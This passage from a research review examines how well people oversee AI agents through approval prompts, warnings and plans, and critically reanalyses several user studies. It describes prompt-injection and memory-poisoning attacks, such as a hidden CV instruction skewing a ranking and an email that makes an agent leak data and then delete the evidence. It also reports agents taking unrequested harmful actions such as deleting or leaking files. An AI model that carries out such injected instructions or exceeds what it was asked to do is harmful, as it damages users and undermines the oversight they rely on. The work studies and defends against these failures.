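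The checkmarks may be partly responsible. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green checkmark beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that seeing a set of these checkmarks could have raised confidence. The ledger in the approval experiment has no equivalent, since it describes the consequence and the approver judges it. Nobody has tested whether this design difference explains the difference in results.

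### Detail, time and confidence

In the approval experiment, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 38.6 with the more detailed log, and the workload score rose from 27.3 to 44.3. The ledger removed about 5.4 of the additional 22.3 seconds (interval 0.1 to 11.0) but hardly changed the workload score. Better organisation apparently saved people some searching, but they still had to read the evidence.

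Confidence looks like a point of disagreement between the two sets of experiments. Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched performance better with the ledger, while the Microsoft participants became surer of their mistakes. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because of how Hossain and colleagues measured confidence. They used the Brier score, the average of

$$(\text{stated confidence} - \text{outcome})^2,$$

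where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the ledger.

However, the score also falls when people simply make more correct decisions. Take someone who is right with probability $p$ and always states a confidence of $p$. The expected score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Overall accuracy was 68.3% with the short description and 80.8% with the ledger, which gives 0.216 and 0.155. That difference accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The volunteers may still have been as sure of their wrong decisions as the Microsoft participants were, because an average over all decisions doesn't show confidence in the wrong ones separately.

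Other work suggests that misplaced confidence is common when nothing signals a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that passed the available checks but had a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, sometimes after running generic checks that could not have exposed them. An email that leaks a price list resembles the hidden defect because it sends without an error message.

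Approvers also need to understand the details they are shown. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, studied the requests that cryptocurrency wallets ask their owners to sign, which often consist of raw code. They showed 64 experienced users the ordinary screen and another 64 a version that added a plain-language explanation and labelled requests green, yellow or red according to risk. The second group identified risky requests more accurately and reported a lower workload. Participants could have done well by following the colours, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

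In their preliminary work, thirty people looked at eight signing requests, one of which would grant unlimited spending. They gave that request the highest average risk rating of the eight, 4.33 out of 5, yet 40% said they would sign it. Nearly the same share, 43.3%, would sign an ordinary spending request rated 2.93. The averages do not show whether the people who would sign the unlimited request also saw the risk. If some did, recognising a danger is not enough to make people refuse.

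In one small study, people who had all the facts made no unsafe approvals. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) compared three text layouts of the same facts about proposed software changes. Ten experienced researchers and developers reviewed two cases in each layout, and all the cases needed intervention. They scored 18 out of 20 with plain source fragments and 20 out of 20 with each of the two more organised layouts. One person lost both points because of how they read a label, but still made the right decision. Scores this high leave no room to show whether a better layout helps. They suggest that experts can handle short, well-summarised cases in almost any layout, but this may not be true of a volunteer reviewing a 12-step log.

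### How far the results carry over

The approval experiment has some weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. Hossain and colleagues say that they assigned participants to the interfaces, but they don't say the assignment was random. If more careful people happened to get the ledger, it would look better than it is. The study was also not preregistered (they did not publish an analysis plan before collecting data), and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The participants were unpaid volunteers who had nothing at stake if they approved a bad request.

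The Microsoft participants are also unrepresentative because they work at a technology firm and have used agents before, so they probably know more than most users about how agents fail. They had several minutes for each answer and were looking for mistakes, but they still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. This suggests that ordinary users would miss at least as many, though their tasks might be easier.

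Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a different population, 113 people without a professional background in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of those seven, close to the 43.3% among participants shown exact arguments in the approval experiment. The similarity may be coincidental, since the tasks were different and the agent overreached without any outside attack. Yan also used the same description of each action in every condition, so the study does not measure the effect of the display. Still, the result makes it less likely that the high unsafe approval rates are peculiar to one group of volunteers.

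A bigger problem is that bad requests were more common in these studies than in ordinary use, where most prompts are harmless. They made up half the requests in the approval experiment and seven of 18 in Yan's study. This gave participants much more reason to stay alert than real approvers have, so real approvers' unsafe approval rates are probably higher than those in the table.

The share of bad requests also changes the balance of costs. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is forbidden and that approvers otherwise behave as they did in the experiment. Over 10,000 requests, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop

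$$100 \times (0.550 - 0.242) \approx 31$$

more forbidden requests. It would also lead approvers to refuse

$$9{,}900 \times (0.917 - 0.858) \approx 580$$

more harmless ones, or about 19 for every additional forbidden request stopped. At the median decision times, the reviewing would take about 47 extra hours. That could be a good bargain for bank transfers and a poor one for calendar entries. The figure for harmless requests is fragile, because it extrapolates from a difference of seven approvals out of 120, and people who rarely see a bad request might refuse fewer harmless ones.

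### No direct test of truncation

None of these experiments isolates the effect of truncating an email or document. The comparison between the short description and the exact arguments comes closest, but a description may or may not mention the important part of a long message, whereas a preview that stops after 140 characters omits everything after that point. In the Microsoft studies, participants could always open the full record.

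*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared partial and complete approval displays, but with simulated approvers and language models instead of people. There seems to be no published experiment that shows human approvers the same message either cut short or in full.

Researchers could show some approvers the first 140 characters of the reply to the supplier and others all 2,000. Half of the harmful versions of the reply would give the competitors' prices in the opening, where both groups could see them, and the other half would give them further down, where only the second group could.

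When the prices are below the opening, the comparison measures the benefit of making them visible. When they are in the opening, both groups can see them, so if approvers shown the full text do worse, that would mean the extra length makes people read less carefully. The researchers should also record how often approvers expand the short version, and include enough harmless replies to make the harmful ones rare.

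## Experiments on whether people notice a manipulated agent

The volunteers in the approval experiment knew their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests were bad. People using an agent at work usually have something else to finish, and nobody has told them to look for a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recreated that situation with 303 people, who each worked through ordinary tasks with an agent that an attack had already compromised. The researchers asked only afterwards whether anything had seemed odd.

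### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Participants joined through Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for research. About half used language models every day, and 39% had IT or other technical jobs. Each participant completed three of the study's nine scenarios in a session of about 40 minutes.

In one scenario, the participant had to pick the best candidate from a set of CVs, and a hidden instruction in one CV skewed the agent's ranking. In another, the participant reviewed and answered email, and a malicious message made the agent leak private information in an automatic reply and then delete it. The other scenarios involved cover letters, medical reports, web research, travel, appointments and two programming tasks. Five scenarios used indirect prompt injection, three interfered with the agent's memory, and one with a tool.

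The survey after the tasks asked, "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output?" Li and colleagues counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. To count as identifying the manipulation, a participant also had to describe it correctly.

Each participant received one of three warnings. Some saw a notice once, at the start. Others saw an icon and a short warning beside every reply from the agent. For the rest, a dialog box interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge the box before continuing.

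| Warning | Everyone who noticed | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer people could explain what had happened. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues report that 2.7% of participants identified the manipulation. That figure seems to cover only participants given the one-time notice, because the figure for those given the alert is 17.2%.

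Counting "Unsure" as noticing is generous. All nine scenarios contained a manipulation, so the results can't show how often people would have answered "Unsure" about an agent that was working properly. Participants who had seen warnings throughout the session might have chosen that answer out of caution, without spotting anything. The identification rate is a useful check because caution alone doesn't enable someone to describe a manipulation correctly. That rate also rose with the alert, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

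The percentages also appear to be shares of completed tasks, not of people. The results tables list 183 people with the one-time notice, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%. But at three tasks each, they completed 549 tasks, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other percentages in the table fit the same calculation. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one task. The per-task figure is the relevant one for a single action, but it does not mean that more than 90% of people noticed nothing all session.

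The evidence was also easier to find in some scenarios than in others. Participants choosing a candidate had the CVs and could compare them with the agent's ranking, so those who missed the manipulation probably didn't check. In the email scenario, the agent deleted the reply that contained the leak, so participants who looked in the mailbox later may have found nothing wrong. They may have missed the manipulation because the reply was no longer visible. The overall noticing rates combine both kinds of miss.

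### What a stronger warning adds

The group sizes reported for the comparison between warnings are inconsistent. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned participants to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results tables list 183 people with the one-time notice, 60 with the constant reminder and 60 with the alert. The published percentages fit only the uneven groups. For example, a group of 103 cannot produce a rate of exactly 20.0%, whether the rate is calculated from people or tasks.

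Random assignment with equal chances would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one group, so the results probably came from a different procedure than the one in the paper. Uneven groups do not bias a comparison by themselves, but if the researchers recruited some groups later than others, for instance, the participants may have differed in more than the warning they saw. Technical professionals made up 38% of the notice group, 48% of the reminder group and 35% of the alert group.

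Suppose the groups were comparable after all. The difference between the alert and the one-time notice is then

$$0.164 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.086 \times 0.914}{549} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{180}} \approx 0.164 \pm 0.067.$$

This calculation treats one person's three tasks as independent, which makes the margin too narrow. In the worst case, where each person gives the same answer three times, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ to about 0.117, which still leaves zero outside the interval. The main reason to doubt that stronger warnings beat the one-time notice is therefore how people got into the groups, not the sample size. The alert and the constant reminder differ by only 5 points, give or take about 9 even if the tasks are independent, which is too small a difference to support the claim that a warning has to interrupt people.

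Only 24% of participants given the one-time notice said they had seen it, so the group's results are close to what one would expect with no warning.

The alert also showed participants when to look, which the other warnings did not, because it appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. An ordinary approval prompt appears before both harmless and harmful actions. To show an alert only when the output is suspicious, a product would need software that detects manipulation, and if that software were reliable, the harness could block the action instead. Even with the alert, participants reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks.

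How much the alert helped depended on the scenario. In the cover-letter task, 6.3% of participants noticed something with the one-time notice and 40% with the alert. In web research, the rate rose from 9.8% to 50%. The increase was much smaller for travel (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a letter is easier to inspect than an itinerary or a mailbox. This is plausible, but they did not measure effort. Participants may also have had less evidence in the email and travel scenarios. If the 60 people with the alert were evenly spread over the scenarios, 15% is three people out of 20, so the increase for email could be due to chance.

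Warnings can also reassure people who miss the problem. Participants who noticed nothing often said that they trusted agents more after the session, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One technical professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among participants given the alert, those who missed the manipulation rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 versus 3.96). The higher rating is weak evidence for the design because it comes from people the alert failed to help, although Li and colleagues take it as a sign that users value the interruption.

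### Attention on the task

Li and colleagues attribute many of the misses to what they call task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on finishing the task that they have no attention left for security. One participant said they were "more focused on solving problems" and had not noticed any risk alerts. The low share of people who saw the opening notice also fits this account. However, the researchers inferred attention from comments and survey answers. Participants who reported more stress during the tasks were about as likely to notice something as those who reported less (8.2% and 8.4%), so simple overload does not seem to explain the misses.

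*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, using dark patterns, which are deceptive interface designs such as a pre-ticked box or a confusingly worded question. Each of 22 participants completed eight web tasks alone and oversaw an agent on eight others. The researchers built a website with one deceptive design for each of the 16 tasks and did not tell participants what the study was about.

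For the tasks with oversight, participants watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could pause the video. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

Participants avoided the deceptive design more often with the agent than alone in ten tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it either way. (Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of 16 tasks, which matches their table only if the four ties count as improvements.) Oversight helped most where the website had preselected a bad setting. Working alone, 33% of people changed the setting, while 80% avoided the harm with the agent. For trick questions, the share who avoided the harm rose from 45% alone to 82% with the agent.

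A person working alone differs from a person with an agent in two ways, though, because the agent avoids some traps on its own. In a separate test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Averaging the published rates separately for these tasks shows more clearly what the people contributed.

| Tasks | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
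|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks that Operator handled safely by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tasks in which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

In the 11 tasks, people mostly had to let the agent continue. The other five were closer to an approval prompt, because the agent left the decision to the person. People did better on these five than when working alone, but in nearly half the cases they did not avoid the deceptive design. Each task had only 10 to 12 people per condition, so the averages are rough.

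Some participants who avoided a deceptive design had not recognised it. Participants often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The chain of four conditions leaves out these lucky refusals. They prevent harm, but all 16 tasks contained a deceptive design, so the study can't show how often such caution would stop harmless work.

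Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing an agent and 59% when alone. With 176 answers in each condition, the seven-point difference could easily be chance. The interviews are better evidence that oversight narrows attention. Four people said they had looked only at the item the agent selected and missed manipulative claims about other products. Two had inspected only the browser tab the agent opened. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

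Tang and colleagues also conclude from the interviews that oversight adds mental load. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing something. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent is doing leaves less time to look at the website.

An approval prompt probably narrows attention in a similar way, since it shows only the action the agent chose. The purchasing manager in the earlier example sees a reply to the supplier and judges whether it is good. She is less likely to ask what else was in the supplier's email.

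### Trust in a plausible process

Tang and colleagues saw participants intervene at the first sign of unexpected behaviour and otherwise accept the agent's choices without much thought. This works well against an agent that behaves strangely, but a manipulated agent may behave normally. In the email example, it reads the message, drafts a polite reply and asks to send it, as usual.

People in other studies described the same habit. One of Li and colleagues' participants "only checked the first few things" and trusted the agent once those matched. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, and one said they stopped examining the work once they knew the system was doing a good job. These are self-reports, mostly given afterwards, but they come from different tasks and match the behaviour Tang and colleagues observed.

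Li and colleagues also found that when participants had little trust in the agent's correctness during a task, they noticed something unusual 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% when they had more trust. The gap was similar between participants who thought the output did not match what they expected and those who thought it did (24.3% against 6.9%). These results are harder to interpret because someone who has just spotted a strange result will naturally trust the agent less and call the output inconsistent, so the noticing may have caused the low trust.

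Measuring trust before the tasks avoids this problem, but two analyses of initial trust disagree. In one, people who noticed a manipulation had started with slightly lower trust than those who didn't (3.68 versus 3.96 out of 5). In the other, people with low and high initial trust noticed at nearly the same rate (8.2% and 8.3%). The second analysis seems to cover only part of the sample, since both rates are well below the 14.1% for all participants. The paper also reports the p-value for the first comparison as 0.021 in the text but 0.007 in the table. The study is therefore weak evidence that sceptical people are safer.

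### Checks that cannot reveal the flaw

People sometimes check and still miss the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this in the programming experiment mentioned earlier. The 36 participants completed 71 tasks in which the agent's code had a hidden defect and the result was usable. They fixed the defect in 28 (39%).

Participants had to run a standard set of tests before handing in the code, and the defective code passed them. The researchers then tracked what else participants did.

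| How far participants got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some further check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge would check a real requirement but miss the defect. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero.

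The counts can be written as a chain like the one for approvals:

$$\frac{35}{71} \times \frac{30}{35} \times \frac{26}{30} \approx 0.49 \times 0.86 \times 0.87 \approx 0.37.$$

Participants failed most often at the first step, where about half the time they never produced evidence that could expose the defect. When they had that evidence, they usually understood it. An approver reading an email doesn't have to construct a test, because the harmful sentence is already in the text, but they can still make the same mistake. They might put some effort into checking the recipient, the delivery date and the tone of the supplier reply, but none of these checks would reveal the competitors' prices further down.

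Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but neither device reliably showed whether a person would catch a defect. In tasks where people caught it, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time. They also took 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes would have helped people who missed the defect.

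Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while the share of tasks in which they made some further check stayed at about 91%. Apparently, they understood better what their checks found. Practice, rather than the feedback, could also explain the improvement, since everyone had completed three tasks by then.

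A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, catching a bad action would do little to keep an approver attentive after even one harmless action.

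### Confidence and expertise

In the programming study, participants who missed the hidden defect were nearly as confident as those who fixed it. On a scale of 1 to 5, those who fixed it rated their confidence at 4.30 on average in the first half and 4.22 in the second, compared with 4.12 and 3.94 for those who missed it. Participants gave a rating of 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Detection rates ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. An approver who feels sure about a request is therefore not much more likely to be right than one who feels less sure.

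Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a product could not use a fixed threshold to decide which approvals to review again.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they measured confidence in advance. Three quarters of their participants felt able to spot problems with AI, but the more confident participants noticed something in 8.0% of tasks, compared with 8.9% for the less confident.

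They also report a gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it. Participants rated the medical scenario as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed the manipulation in only 7.3% of cases. However, participants gave these ratings in a survey after the tasks, so the ratings show that people could recognise a serious problem when asked about it, not that they were thinking about the danger while they worked.

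The two studies seem to conflict on expertise. In Li and colleagues' study, technical professionals noticed less than other participants under every warning, which Li and colleagues call an "expert's paradox". In the two programming scenarios, where their knowledge should have helped most, professionals noticed 0.0% and 9.1% of the manipulations, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust how it works without checking.

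The paper reports no significance test for these differences. Across all three warnings, professionals noticed the manipulation in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and everyone else in 84 of 552 (15.2%). The difference is 2.9 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points even if every task is treated as independent. The data are therefore weak evidence that technical expertise makes people worse at noticing. They are better evidence that it doesn't help much, which matters to companies that rely on technical staff to approve agent actions.

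The result for education is statistically stronger. Participants with at least a master's degree noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education (p = 0.003). Li and colleagues interpret this as another case of the expert's paradox. But a degree is a poor measure of whether someone knows the subject of a particular task, and the researchers tested ten such factors, so the finding needs repeating.

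Skill did help in the programming study, where beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups at either end were small, with six and seven people, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The studies may conflict because they defined expertise differently. Dissanayake and colleagues measured participants' skill in the language of the code they had to check. Li and colleagues classified people by their technical background and then averaged over scenarios that included medical reports and travel bookings. A programmer has no special advantage in spotting an inflated ticket price. Someone who knows which prices are confidential is most likely to catch the leaked price list, and that person may not be the one who understands the agent best.

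Both studies took place in artificial conditions, and one programming participant said they put in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes. People might check more carefully when their own money or job is at risk.

### Preventing a bad action or correcting it

If people so often miss what they are shown, reducing the number of bad actions that reach them may be more effective. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer for the user, in an experiment with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved.

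The choice of strategy affected how often participants faced a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct the action once it was visible. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but participants did not improve as much at intervening when one occurred. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

The two effects combine in a simple way:

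$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{bad action}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{stopped} \mid \text{bad action})\bigr).$$

Suppose an agent attempts a bad action in 20% of tasks and the user stops 30% of those (these figures are invented). Harm then follows in $0.2 \times 0.7 = 14\%$ of tasks. Halving the number of attempted bad actions reduces this to 7%. If the agent attempted as many as before, users would have to stop 65% of them to get the same result. Given how little the warnings and displays in these studies improved detection, reducing the number of attempts looks easier.

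A plan may be less useful against indirect prompt injection, because a plan to reply to the supplier covers the reply whether or not it includes the competitors' prices. It would help mainly if the injected instruction required an extra step, such as sending a file to a stranger, and the harness kept the agent to the plan the manager had approved.

Chen and colleagues conclude from participants' accounts that, to intervene, people need the controls to do so and must also recognise, while the agent is working, that a particular moment calls for their judgement. Consistent with this, participants in Tang and colleagues' study almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. An approval prompt can mark such a moment, but it may be less effective for someone who has already answered dozens that day.

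## Field records and interviews on approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives the figure in a single sentence without a sample, period or method. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners mentioned earlier, cites the figure as a report of approval fatigue. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%, also without the number of prompts or users.

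Both posts promote a mode that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, so Anthropic had a reason to present manual approval as weak. The figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot verify them.

### What an approval rate can show

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and two reviewers each refuse 70. One reviewer's refusals include all five harmful requests, while the other's include none.

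| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 0 of 5 (0%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Legitimate approval rate | 930 of 995 (93.5%) | 925 of 995 (93.0%) |

The first reviewer is a perfect safeguard and the second is useless, but they have the same approval rate. An approval rate proves mistakes only if harmful requests outnumber refusals. If people approve a share $a$ of all requests and a share $h$ is harmful, then

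$$\text{unsafe approval rate} \geq 1 - \frac{1-a}{h}.$$

In the approval experiment described earlier, where half the requests were harmful, a 93% approval rate would have meant that at least $1 - 0.07/0.5 = 86\%$ of the harmful requests were approved. When harmful requests make up less than 7% of the total, a 93% approval rate doesn't show that any of them were approved. For a 97% approval rate, the threshold is 3%, and harmful requests are probably much rarer than that in everyday coding.

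Anthropic concedes that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands, but argues that an approval rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex. It notes that, by contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a plan gives users more to disagree with. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas few people have a strong opinion about a command that lists the files in a folder. This difference is consistent with reflexive clicking, but it would also appear if users read both kinds of request with the same care.

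The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous too. Taken at face value, it means the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The two posts may also have counted different things.

Three other measurements would help to distinguish the two reviewers in the example. The simplest is reading time. Someone who approves a 2,000-character email within a second of seeing it has not read it. A long delay is weaker evidence, since the person may have been away from the screen, and a second may be enough to read a short command. Another measurement is how often people later reverse what they approved, for example by restoring a deleted file, though this misses any harm they never notice or cannot undo. The most direct is whether they approve a planted test request that is known to be harmful and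 never runs.

### One planted command per session

Anthropic reports a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it only recorded the tester's answer with the vendor.

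Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The dangerous text was on the screen, so these were not cases of hidden content.

The testers did far worse than volunteers in the approval experiment, who refused 57% of unsafe requests when they saw the exact arguments. Unlike those volunteers, the testers were busy with something else and met only one bad request in a session. Their low rate is what one would expect if people become less watchful when harmful requests are rare, though the tasks and participants also differed.

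Still, the testers were probably not clicking completely at random. The post doesn't give their refusal rate for ordinary prompts, but if it was about 3%, as it is for Claude Code's users, then they refused the dangerous command more than four times as often.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. These figures bear most directly on fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fast clickers, who would have missed the command at any point. Choosing at random when to plant the command would reduce this problem but not remove it, because only some people's sessions reach 50 prompts. The post doesn't explain how the vendor chose the moment.

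Fatigue would explain few of the misses even if it caused the whole decline. If testers had kept catching 17% of the commands, as they did early on, they would have missed 83% instead of 86.4%. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have brought a habit of clicking "Allow" from earlier work, which can't be detected in a single session.

Anthropic had a model regrade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database. These sessions are not typical, because the safety systems had selected them. A person may not have approved every harmful action, because many users allow Claude Code to run certain commands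 without asking.

### Users who stop the prompts

An approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear. Claude Code users can write an "allow rule" that lets a type of command run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allow any shell command. Many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

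At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users who tire of prompts and switch them off no longer add approvals to the 97% rate, so it leaves out what may be the clearest sign of fatigue. Wang and colleagues observe that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface", meaning that more and more actions run without review.

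Experienced users are also more willing to work without approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and through the company's API. As The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

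Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a fair alternative to fatigue, and both could be true of the same person. But the reasons people gave for interrupting had little to do with safety. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting also requires the person to be watching and the action to take some time, so the purchasing manager in the earlier example could not interrupt an email that is sent in under a second. And people who reach 750 sessions are self-selected and may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

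Human involvement was also lower for harder work. On the programming interface, 87% of tool calls for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. One might hope for more oversight of complex tasks, but step-by-step approval is most tedious when tasks are long.

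### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Public complaints describe some of what happens when people don't effectively review agents' actions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or were able to do so. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Of these reports, 205 came from the issue trackers of software projects on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They covered 13 agent products, most often Claude Code (97) and OpenAI's Codex (61).

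The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 (for instance, by deleting files it should have archived), and user review to 105.

Of those 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, so at least six involved both. With automatic approval, people had nothing to look at and no chance to refuse the action, so it would be misleading to say they failed to notice something.

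Some of the 31 uninformative prompts hid content, while others showed everything in a form that few people could understand. These two failures are often confused. In one report of the first kind, the prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, not the code in the file. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt of the second kind from Codex, which a user had asked to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and then searched for the result. One option was to approve and not be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chose it to get past one confusing line would have given standing permission for other edits made with that command.

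Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to always allow actions. The reports show that automatic approval was on when things went wrong, but they are weaker evidence of why people had turned it on. Some may have been tired of the prompts, while others may have wanted the agent to work overnight.

The reports also cannot show how often agents cause damage or how often approvers fail. Nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from, and people rarely post about a session in which they refused a bad command and carried on. Unnoticed harm is missing too, except for cases that security researchers discover. Only 158 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without a demonstrated effect.

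Even the narrower question of whether automatic approval makes trouble more likely has no answer here. It was a factor in 80 reports and not in the other 210. If $s$ is the share of all sessions that ran with automatic approval, and every problem was equally likely to be reported, the relative risk is

$$\frac{80/210}{s/(1-s)}.$$

If 10% of sessions used automatic approval, a reported problem would be 3.4 times as likely in those sessions as in the others. If 25% did, the risk would be almost the same (1.1 times), and if 40% did, automatic approval would appear safer (0.6 times). We can't determine the actual share from the finding that 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, because it covers only one product and dates from after the reporting period.

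The reports are more useful for showing what kinds of things go wrong and how severe they can be. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly unrecoverable. Among cases that recorded whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed only later and 8% stayed unaware. Counting the approvals that users later reversed would therefore miss some of the worst ones.

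### Why practitioners keep clicking "Allow"

Researchers have to ask people for their own reasons, and *Let the Agent Do It?* did so through interviews and a survey. Between June and August 2026, the researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden and most of them daily users of AI assistants. They recruited the interviewees mainly through professional contacts and stopped when new interviews yielded no new themes. They then turned the themes into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. They put the questions about permissions to 107 of these, leaving out the eight who had not noticed agents asking for permission, so the survey may have missed some of the people least attentive to prompts.

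Several interviewees described fatigue in the usual sense. One had been quite concerned about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". The same person said there were too many to go through. Another read every request and approved it by hand, and found it exhausting.

Other explanations had more to do with the job. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver. Another felt that stopping to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent, and sometimes bypassed permissions from the start. Three paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment where it could do limited damage. Some also relaxed after an agent had performed reliably several times.

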